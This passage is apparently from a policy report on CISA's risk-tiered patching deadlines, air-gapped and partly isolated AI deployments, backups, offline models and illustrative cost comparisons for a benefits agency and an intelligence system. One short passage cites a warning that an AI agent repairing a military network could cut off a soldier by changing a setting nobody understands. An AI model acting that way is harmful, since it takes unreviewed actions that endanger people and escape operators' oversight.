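In June 2026 CISA replaced its flat patching deadlines for US civilian agencies with deadlines that depend on whether outsiders can reach the machine over the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and whether the flaw gives them total or partial control. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes the resulting tiers.

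| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 3 days, with a check for intruders | Attackers already use the flaw, and it gives total control |
| 3 days | Attackers don't yet use it, but the machine is exposed and they could automate an attack that gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws that attackers already use |
| 60 days | The machine isn't exposed, and an automated attack would give only partial control |
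| Next major upgrade | None of the four risks applies |

Earlier federal deadlines averaged two to three weeks. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of flaws would fall under the three-day deadlines and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline today. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to comply, and FedRAMP (2026) requires the cloud companies it certifies to adopt matching rules by then.

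These rules give agencies longer to fix many flaws on machines that outsiders can't reach. But Tenable reads the top tier as applying whether or not the machine is exposed. A benefits office that receives updates on a monthly disk could meet the 60-day deadline but would miss the 14-day and three-day ones, so it needs a procedure for urgent disks. CISA's directive doesn't bind national security systems, which include most of the networks that are actually air-gapped. The owners of those systems set their own deadlines, and outsiders can seldom find out what the deadlines are or whether anyone meets them.

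### Forty days open, but to whom?

The exposure from one flaw is the number of days between the first working exploit and the patch:

exposure = day of the patch − day of the exploit, or zero if the patch comes first

If an exploit appears on day 5, the connected office that patches on day 3 is never exposed, while the isolated office that patches on day 45 is exposed for 40 days. The difference depends on how quickly the connected office patches and when the exploit appears. The table counts days from the patch's release and uses the 43-day median from Verizon's report for a typical connected organisation.

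| First exploit | Connected, patched on day 3 | Connected, patched on day 43 | Isolated, patched on day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days before the patch, as with PHP | 7 days | 47 days | 49 days |
| Day 5 | 0 days | 38 days | 40 days |
| Day 80, Garrity's median | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |

The isolated office does far worse than a connected office that patches quickly, but barely worse than a typical connected one. An agency should therefore use its own records to compare the air gap with its current patching speed.

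The risk per unpatched day also differs. Anyone scanning the internet can find an unpatched server connected to it, but an isolated server is exposed only to an attacker already inside the network, such as a dishonest employee or malware that came in on a disk. Suppose an exposed server has a 5% chance of a break-in each day, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker is already inside the isolated network. If the exploit comes four days before the patch, the fast connected office faces about a 30% chance of a break-in over its seven days, compared with 1% for the isolated office. If the exploit comes on day 5, the connected office faces no risk from this flaw, while the isolated office still faces 1%.

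About 23% of exploited flaws are of the early kind. If the connected office always patches the others in time, its average risk per flaw is 23% of 30%, or about 7%. Isolation is then the better choice if the chance that an attacker is already inside is below 7%. With a 1% daily chance of a break-in, which may be more realistic because few of the PHP attacks succeeded, the threshold drops to 1.6%. Nobody has good figures for either probability.

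Isolation is worth the delay in repairs for a small enclave with few users, few incoming files and valuable secrets, but not for a large network, where an attacker may well have a foothold among tens of thousands of users and thousands of machines. If so, isolation gives little protection against flaws that let an intruder on one machine gain more rights. These flaws accounted for 536 of Microsoft's 1,235 fixes in November.

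The delay is also a problem when a file can carry the exploit. In October Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw, already used by attackers, that let a specially made file suppress the usual security warnings. An office that accepts tenancy agreements from strangers and carries them inside may deliver such a file to its own unpatched machines. Anyone who can submit a claim could exploit a flaw of this kind during the 40 days. Updates to the software that opens and converts documents should therefore come first on every disk, and the office should convert documents on a machine outside the gap that it can patch quickly.

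### When the patch causes the outage

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the security software it runs on customers' Windows computers. About 8.5 million machines crashed and could not restart, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Some customers had chosen to receive new versions of the software late as a precaution, but their machines crashed too because the setting didn't cover this type of update.

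An office that imported updates by disk would have avoided the fault. Delay gives others time to find bad patches, and even a few hours would have been enough in this case. Faulty patches are not rare. Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch to repair what its September 2026 updates had broken, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws*.

The US National Security Agency's November 2026 outage is a warning against relying on delay alone. On 21 October the NSA joined the FBI and CISA in urging everyone to patch PHP immediately or take their systems offline. On 17 November, 27 days later, the NSA's own internal network for classified information, NSANet, went down. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up as expected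 after the PHP patching. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days and that the agency said on 20 November it was operating normally. Some staff had to stay at home.

Freedom Bunker's *Something Is Very Wrong At The NSA* (2026) repeats a Fox News report that NSANet is air-gapped. If so, an isolated network needed the same patch as everyone else. Millions of other servers had by then run the patch for nearly four weeks without a comparable failure, so the trouble probably lay in how it interacted with the agency's older systems. An intelligence official told CBS News that the volume and speed of changes can overwhelm aging equipment. Patching may not be the whole explanation, because the agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance" and one person told The Record that the network had been unstable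 for weeks. Officials said that there was no cyberattack and that the agency continued to collect foreign intelligence.

An agency can learn about widespread patch faults from other users, but it can find faults specific to its own setup only by testing on its own equipment. A benefits office can keep one spare machine with the same software as the main server, install each patch there first, and run a few dozen settled claims through it before patching the main server. If the office has several servers, it can patch one on the first night and the rest on the next. A three-day deadline leaves time for both the test and the staggered patching if the spare machine already exists.

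### War, fire and the location of the only copy

Until February 2022, Ukrainian law required much of the state's data to stay on servers inside the country. Parliament changed the law a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, and ministries began copying their registers to commercial clouds elsewhere in Europe. An early Russian missile attack targeted a government data centre. Because copies existed abroad, the state could keep paying pensions and issuing documents even if it lost the buildings that held the originals.

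Amazon helped move more than 10 petabytes of Ukrainian public and private data that year. The transfer would have taken about two and a half years over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, so the company flew in suitcase-sized storage devices. A government that waits for a crisis to make its first copy may find the network too slow, and it may not get a week's warning.

South Korea lost government services without an attack on 26 September 2025, when a battery fire at the government's data centre in Daejeon forced officials to shut down 709 systems, including those for postal banking and official documents. Most were still down two weeks later. The fire also destroyed the G-Drive, an online store that held 858 terabytes of work files for about 125,000 officials and had no copy elsewhere. Officials said the drive was too large to back up outside the centre. However, a first full copy over a 1-gigabit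 link would have taken about 79 days, and later backups would have needed to copy only the changes.

Isolation makes a second copy more expensive, because a backup for an isolated system needs another secured room with its own staff and disks and, for an AI system, its own chips. This increases the pressure to keep everything in one building, although isolation did not cause the fire or forbid a second copy. Ukraine accepted the opposite risk by putting state records where foreign companies and governments had some power over them, which was plainly right for a country under bombardment.

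Agencies can combine the two. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important state registers in a data centre in Luxembourg that remains under Estonian control. The benefits office could store an encrypted backup of its case files in another city and keep the key in a third place. It should also back up the assistant's weights, software and retrieval store, and rehearse starting them on the fallback machine, because a copy that nobody has restored may turn out to be incomplete when it is needed.

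### Working without a link

In some places the connection fails more often than the servers do. On 24 July 2025 Starlink satellite internet went down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian units along the whole front lost the connections they used to coordinate drones. An adversary can also jam a radio link or cut a cable, and a ship may stop transmitting to avoid being located. Crews can then still use a model that runs on board, but they lose access to cloud models such as those OpenAI supplies to the Pentagon.

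An older local model can therefore be more useful than a newer remote one. Suppose again that the connected assistant answers 95% of questions correctly when staff can reach it, and the local one answers 85% correctly. If the link works 60% of the time, the connected assistant answers only 57% of all questions correctly. It beats the local one only if the link works more than about 89% of the time. This comparison treats a missing answer as equal to a wrong one. In a medical or targeting decision, a wrong answer can be worse, which counts against the less accurate local model.

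Stanton warned in Harper that an AI agent repairing the network could also cut off an infantryman under fire by changing a setting that nobody understands. Stanton would not allow an agent on the Pentagon's network unless its operators knew what it was doing. Fast automatic repair suits office networks but can be unacceptable where people depend on the connection at that moment.

Office links fail too, though less often. On 11 November 2026, a Microsoft outage interrupted email and Copilot worldwide, KSL reports. A benefits office with its own server could have kept answering housing questions but could not have emailed the letters. For most offices, a printed procedure and the fallback model are enough for a day like that.

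### Investigating a break-in on an isolated network

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes the schedule CISA recommends for the first three days after it lists a dangerous flaw. The right-hand column applies this schedule to an air-gapped office.

| Time after listing | What CISA recommends | Effect of an air gap |
|---|---|---|
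| Within 2 hours | Decide whether the flaw applies, activate the team and set up separate communications | The alert arrives outside, so someone there needs an up-to-date list of the software inside |
| 2–24 hours | Save evidence from the machines' memory, then patch | The tools and the patch have to come in by disk |
| 6–24 hours | Contain the affected systems | Easier, because the attacker probably has no live connection |
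| 24–48 hours | Look for signs of an intruder | Outside specialists can't log in and may lack clearance |
| 48–72 hours | Report and decide what to do next | Staff may be unable to share the findings with other victims |

Responders on a connected network continuously receive warnings from security companies, such as the addresses and file fingerprints that an attacker has used elsewhere. An isolated office gets them only when someone brings them in. The warnings are on average three and a half days old with a weekly disk and 15 days old with a monthly one. This delay matters most against attackers who rewrite their tools as soon as defenders recognise them. The warnings are small text files, so they are well suited to a one-way link into the network, which can bring them in every hour.

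The vendor's engineers can't inspect an isolated machine remotely. The office has to describe the fault by telephone or wait for a visit, and someone has to remove the claimants' details from a log before the office sends it to the vendor. On a secret network, the engineer also needs a clearance. If the vendor has only two cleared engineers and ten agencies discover the same flaw in one week, most of the agencies will have to wait. Before it signs the contract, the office should ask how many cleared engineers the vendor has and request a maximum time for their arrival.

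It should also keep what an investigation needs on the isolated side of the air gap, including tools for copying a machine's memory and a record of how the server normally behaves. Restarting the machine to install the patch erases its memory, so technicians must copy the memory first. A small office won't have anyone who can analyse the copy, but a neighbouring agency with cleared investigators could agree to do it. The two should practise together once a year to find obstacles before an emergency, such as a rule that bars the investigators' laptops from the room.

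When the late patch arrives, the office should look for an intruder before installing it, and change the passwords and keys that the unpatched server held. "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor," CISA warned in a statement quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026). This work is more important after 40 days of exposure than after three.

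## Comparing connected, partly isolated and air-gapped designs with numbers

Late patches, older models and idle servers cost an agency something every year, while a serious break-in may never happen. An official can compare them by putting both on a yearly basis:

yearly cost of a design = sum over attack types of (probability × loss) + cost of controls + value forgone

Probability is the chance that an attack of one type succeeds within a year, and loss is the average damage when it does. Controls are the extra servers, gateways and staff the design needs. Value forgone is the useful work staff would have done with a better-connected system. Every input in the two worked examples below is illustrative.

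### Where the inputs come from

An agency can use past incidents to make a starting estimate of its probability of an incident. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) gives a typical public-sector organisation a 10.9% chance of at least one significant security incident in a year. The figure is a cautious upper estimate because the researchers counted only organisations that already appear in their incident records. It also covers every kind of incident, most of which would not involve an AI system. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) proposes estimating the chance of an incident for each machine, then combining the results for a service or a whole organisation.

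Insurance claims help estimate the loss from a breach. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) examined about 70,000 US claims and divided the losses into payments to attackers, business interruption, response and recovery, and legal liability. Business interruption appeared in about 10% of the claims but made up about 22% of the costs. A benefits agency also has to count harm that no insurer pays for, such as evictions after missed benefit payments.

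The formula needs the mean loss, which can be far from the median. Across all sectors, Cyentia's median loss is $603,000 and its mean is $14 million. Verizon doesn't publish its mean because a few huge losses distort it. Leaving it out is sensible when describing an ordinary incident, but an official who put the median into the formula would leave out most of the expected cost.

The cost of controls can be taken from suppliers' quotes and staff budgets. The value forgone is harder to see, so it needs its own line in the comparison. In a case study of an industrial control system, *Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* (2022) found that the cheapest set of controls had high indirect costs, which would barely show up on invoices. Staff had to be on site, ask for permissions, collect a key and stop using their own USB drives to load data onto air-gapped computers.

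### The benefits agency

Suppose an agency has 100 offices like the one in earlier sections, with 5,000 caseworkers and 2 million families in total. A serious attack costs it $200 million, or $100 per family. In the air-gapped design, each caseworker loses 60 hours of useful help a year, a little over an hour a week. At $50 an hour, that comes to $15 million a year.

In the partly isolated design, the case records and the assistant that reads them are in an enclave. A second assistant, which answers questions about the public rulebook, stays online. The controls row includes only spending beyond what the connected design needs.

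| Illustrative input | Connected | Partly isolated | Air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of record theft | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Yearly chance of corrupted decisions | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Yearly chance of a deliberate shutdown | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| All three together | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Expected loss, at $200 million each | $8 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Extra controls | – | $3 million | – |
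| Value forgone | – | – | $15 million |
| Yearly cost | $8 million | $7 million | $17 million |

In this example, the partly isolated design costs the least. The air gap costs more than twice as much as either alternative, even though the example leaves out the cost of its extra servers and staff. Most of the air gap's remaining risk comes from corrupted decisions, and limiting the assistant's access reduces that risk at a lower cost.

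The air gap costs $15 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a loss by three percentage points, so it beats the connected design only if the loss exceeds $15 million / 0.03 = $500 million. At that loss, the connected and air-gapped designs both cost $20 million a year, including expected losses, and the partly isolated design costs $13 million. The air gap becomes the cheapest of the three only when the loss exceeds $1.2 billion.

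In the example, the partly isolated design comes out only $1 million ahead of the connected one, assuming caseworkers lose no time by using two assistants. If each caseworker lost about five minutes a week, that advantage would disappear.

The result also depends on size. A single office with 50 caseworkers and 20,000 families would lose $2 million in a serious attack, so halving a 4% annual chance of one would save it an average of $40,000 a year. That is less than the cost of one full-time administrator to run an enclave. Small offices therefore need to share an enclave or keep their assistant away from case files.

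The Gordon-Loeb model gives a rough check on the spending. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under their assumptions about how spending reduces breaches, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) restates this result. For the connected agency, which has an expected loss of $8 million, the limit is about $2.9 million. The $3 million enclave is slightly over the limit but still saves more than it costs. The agency should check whether a cheaper version would give it most of the protection.

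### The intelligence analysis system

Suppose 2,000 analysts use an AI system to search and compare secret reports. If a foreign state got into it, the damage might include exposed informants, collection programmes that have to start again and bad decisions based on altered reports. Suppose also that this damage would total $5 billion. No accounting method can produce that figure, so senior officials would have to agree on it.

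| Illustrative input | Connected | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the loss | 10% | 2% |
| Expected loss, at $5 billion | $500 million | $100 million |
| Value forgone | – | $60 million |
| Yearly cost | $500 million | $160 million |

The value forgone equals 300 hours a year for each analyst at $100 an hour, or more than six hours a week. Isolation still saves $340 million a year. It cuts the chance of a loss by eight percentage points, so it breaks even when the loss would be $60 million / 0.08 = $750 million.

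Isolation would also pass the 37% test, which allows about $184 million of spending against an expected loss of $500 million.

### Which input reverses each choice

An official can test a result by changing one input at a time, holding the others fixed, until a different design becomes the cheapest.

| Input | Benefits agency (partly isolated is cheapest) | Intelligence system (isolated is cheapest) |
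|---|---|---|
| Loss | $200 million; connected wins below $150 million, air gap above $1.2 billion | $5 billion; connected wins below $750 million |
| Chance when connected | 4%; connected wins below 3.5% | 10%; connected wins below 3.2% |
| Chance when partly isolated | 2%; connected wins above 2.5% | – |
| Chance when air-gapped or isolated | 1%; no lower figure makes the air gap cheapest | 2%; connected wins above 8.8% |
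| Extra controls | $3 million; connected wins above $4 million | – |
| Value forgone | $15 million; air gap wins below $5 million | $60 million; connected wins above $400 million |

For the benefits agency, the connected and partly isolated designs are nearly tied. An error of half a percentage point in either probability would reverse their ranking, and nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely. The case against the air gap is much stronger, because even an air gap that removed all risk would cost $15 million a year, more than twice as much as the enclave.

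Connecting would become the better choice only if the intelligence agency were wrong by a factor of three or more on some input. If the loss and its probability when connected were both half the agency's estimates, isolation would still cost less, at $110 million compared with $125 million for connecting.

### Objections to putting numbers on state attacks

Some security specialists think that such calculations make guesses look more reliable than they are. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists three difficulties: attackers adapt to new defences, which makes past data obsolete; few organisations publish data on rare and costly incidents; and attacks can spread from one system to another.

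The figure for how much a control reduces risk becomes less reliable when attackers adapt. If the benefits agency moves its records into an enclave, a foreign state may stop attacking the website and start sending harmful files through the gateway. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) extended the Gordon–Loeb model to include an attacker who responds rationally, and found that the original model generally recommends too little spending. In some cases a defender could reasonably spend up to the whole potential loss. The original model's 37% limit is therefore a poor reason to refuse a control that protects against a determined state.

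The agency can account for adaptation by estimating each probability as it would be after attackers change their methods. The enclave cuts the chance of a loss from 4% to 2%, but it is worth its cost only if that chance stays below 2.5%. Attackers would erase its advantage by reversing a quarter of the reduction. In the intelligence example, they would have to reverse 85% of the reduction.

Breaking the probability into parts also helps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm it does. The agency's 4% might represent 20 hostile groups, each making two attempts a year with a 0.1% chance of success. The air gap's 1% might represent five groups, each making one attempt a year with a 0.2% chance, because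 only the more capable groups would try. Experts can then debate the number of groups, which intelligence reports might help to settle, rather than the 1% itself.

Rare losses are the hardest to estimate because one event can change the average. CISA (2024) used Cyentia's earlier records of 1,893 incidents when it proposed a rule on reporting cyber incidents. The mean loss was over $25 million, but it would be about $19 million without the largest loss, which was $12 billion.

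A range shows the uncertainty in losses better than a single figure. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) suggests fitting a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of large losses, to a sector's median and 95th-percentile losses. The agency can then multiply the curve's average loss by the yearly chance of an incident to estimate its expected yearly loss. The table does this with Cyentia's 2025 figures and the 10.9% chance for public bodies.

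| If the agency resembles | Median loss | 95th-percentile loss | Average loss from the curve | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical public body | $214,000 | $18 million | $8 million | $0.9 million |
| An organisation with revenue over $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266 million | $154 million | $17 million |

The example's $8 million lies between these extremes. If an enclave halves the expected annual loss and costs $3 million a year, it pays for itself only when that loss exceeds $6 million. A typical public body should therefore stay connected and spend the money on basic security, but an agency that pays benefits to millions of families has a good case for an enclave.

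The true figures could be higher than both estimates. The log-normal curve is known to understate the most extreme losses. Fitted to Cyentia's figures for all sectors, it gives an average of $11 million, while the actual average was $14 million. Public records also usually leave out indirect harm. Verizon describes its insured losses as a minimum, and insurance limits capped the recorded losses for the worst 2.5% of its software supply-chain claims, which exceeded $100 million. For comparison, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the global average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, a fortieth of the loss in the benefits example.

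An official who can't estimate a loss can ask how large it would have to be to change the decision. The US budget office recommends this break-even analysis when agencies can't put a price on important benefits, and CISA says its parent department has used it for terrorist attacks. An intelligence agency only has to decide whether losing its secrets would cost more than $750 million, without having to defend the figure of $5 billion. CISA quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that such analysis makes officials state their assumptions, so that others can test and later revisit them. The method can't help when plausible losses range from below the break-even point to above it, as they do for the benefits agency.

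A panel of experts can narrow a range of estimates. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists to make estimates for one attack scenario, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. A benefits agency can ask its own panel an easier question, such as whether a connected system has more or less than a 3.5% chance of a serious loss.

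As the earlier example of ten departments showed, shared failures make the worst year much worse. A government with 100 agencies like this one has an expected loss of $800 million a year whether or not the agencies fail together. But if a single flaw exposes them all at once, the government loses nothing in most years and $20 billion in about one year in 25. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) explains that a massive cloud failure threatens insurers in the same way, because they rely on most customers not claiming at once.

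Shared failures appear to be a real danger. In Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition*, which covers incidents that spread to several organisations, supply-chain compromises caused the largest losses and hit the most secondary victims. State-affiliated attackers caused more than $10 billion of the losses.

A worst-case limit handles this better than an average. Suppose that nine in ten serious attacks on the benefits agency cost $50 million and the tenth costs $1.55 billion. The average is still $200 million, so the formula gives the same ranking. But the finance ministry could cap the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion at one in 500. The connected design, at one in 250, would fail, and the partly isolated design would just pass. If the ministry tightened the limit to one in 1,000, only the air gap would pass, at an extra cost of $10 million a year. The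 ministry should set this limit, because an individual agency has no reason to consider what happens if 99 others fail on the same day.

Published methods can also go wrong. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) multiplies how often losses occur by their size, and separates direct costs from later ones such as lawsuits. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that many users of FAIR understate the worst cases because they assume that extreme losses are very unlikely and that risks are independent. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) combines FAIR with a game in which the attacker responds to the defender. It estimates 0.84 successful attacks a year, using a 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts and a chance of success taken from a severity score, but an attack on one company is too little evidence for setting another organisation's budget.

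### Choices between the extremes

The partly isolated design sorts data by sensitivity, as the national grading rules in Japan and South Korea do. It saves money only if staff follow the sorting. If caseworkers paste case notes into the online assistant to avoid signing in to the one in the enclave, the chance of a loss could easily rise from 2% to 2.5%, the point at which the enclave stops being worthwhile. Signing in to the enclave therefore has to be quick, and the online assistant should reject text that contains claimants' reference numbers. Sorting can also limit the damage at an intelligence agency, as in the 2026 CIA breach, which reportedly reached only an unclassified system.

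The agency can spend its $3 million on the controls that experts consider most useful. Gekker and colleagues consulted specialists, who ranked permission rules for AI agents third in importance among AI security measures and incident-response playbooks third in cost-effectiveness.

Another option is to stay connected in normal times and disconnect when the danger rises. This makes sense because attacks come in bursts, often after somebody discovers a flaw, as Callegaro and colleagues note. Suppose that half of the connected agency's yearly risk falls within 30 days of alerts. If it worked as an air-gapped system on those days, its costs would be:

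- $4 million of expected loss during the rest of the year
- $1 million of expected loss during the alerts, a quarter of what it would be if the agency stayed connected
- $1.2 million of value forgone, which is 30 days' share of $15 million

The total is $6.2 million, so this plan costs less than the partly isolated design if the agency can stay ready to disconnect for less than about $0.8 million a year. But the plan depends on getting warnings in time. Victims of the SolarWinds attack had no warning for months, and disconnecting does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

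Staff need to rehearse the switch to isolated operation because it has to work in an emergency. The agency should decide who may order it at night, which links staff cut first and who tells the vendor. The agency also needs a local copy of the model, a local sign-in service and recent copies of the rulebook and records. Staff should practise paying urgent claims while disconnected, then practise reconnecting, including checking everything that came in on disks and installing the patches they missed. A rehearsal that lasts a full working day is likely to expose links nobody had listed, such as a printer that needs an online licence.

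Thiergart and colleagues apply a slower version of this idea to AI laboratories. Their task force wants a laboratory to be able to reach the top security level within six months of deciding to do so, so the draft puts the slowest preparations first. An agency that might need a permanent air gap can likewise choose a server room that it could later seal, buy equipment without wireless parts and secure the contractual right to a local copy of the model. These choices cost little now but would be expensive in a crisis.

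A backup model protects against losing the main one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which examines how insurers could cover AI agents, warns that many businesses depend on a few model providers and that a provider can withdraw a model abruptly. It adds that one provider's model families may fail in different ways. A backup from a different family by the same provider would have helped during the June 2026 export order but not after the February ban on all of Anthropic's products, so the backup should come from another developer.

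Suppose the assistant is worth $30 million a year to the agency, and there is a 10% chance each year of losing it for 18 days, as users of Fable 5 did. The expected loss is about $150,000 a year. A second model that could do 80% of the work would be worth about $120,000 a year, roughly the cost of the eight-chip server in the earlier example. If replacing the model took 180 days, the period the Pentagon allowed, the second model would be worth ten times as much.

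### Events that should reopen the decision

When the agency files its comparison, it should list beside each input the value at which a different design would come out ahead, so that a later official can see which changes matter. Jack Freund of the Cyentia Institute advises treating patterns of cyber risk as "time sensitive, not timeless".

| Event | Input to estimate again |
|---|---|
| A new AI model, or a freely available tool built on one, makes attacks easier | Chance of a loss in every design |
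| Attackers breach the vendor or another agency with the same software | Chance of a loss, and the number of agencies that could fail together |
| The assistant gets a new tool, such as the power to change payments | Chance and size of the loss |
| The agency adds a new set of records or merges with another agency | Size of the loss |
| Tests on settled claims show that the isolated model has fallen well behind newer ones | Value forgone |
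| The vendor withdraws a model, changes its terms or offers a local copy | Value forgone and cost of controls |
| A rehearsal fails, or an auditor finds an unlisted connection | Chance of a loss in the isolated designs |
| A military or diplomatic crisis involves a state with strong hackers | Chance of a loss, and whether to disconnect now |

The first event can happen without anyone finding a flaw in the agency's systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, whose release changed the risks simply because the model could do more than earlier ones.

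Better data should also prompt a review. On 9 November 2026 CISA introduced a more detailed form for reporting incidents, but its rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report them was still under White House review two days later, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). If the rule takes effect, agencies may be able to replace some of their guesses with recorded frequencies. They should also schedule a review at least once a year, because no single event would reveal that a model is falling slightly further behind each month.
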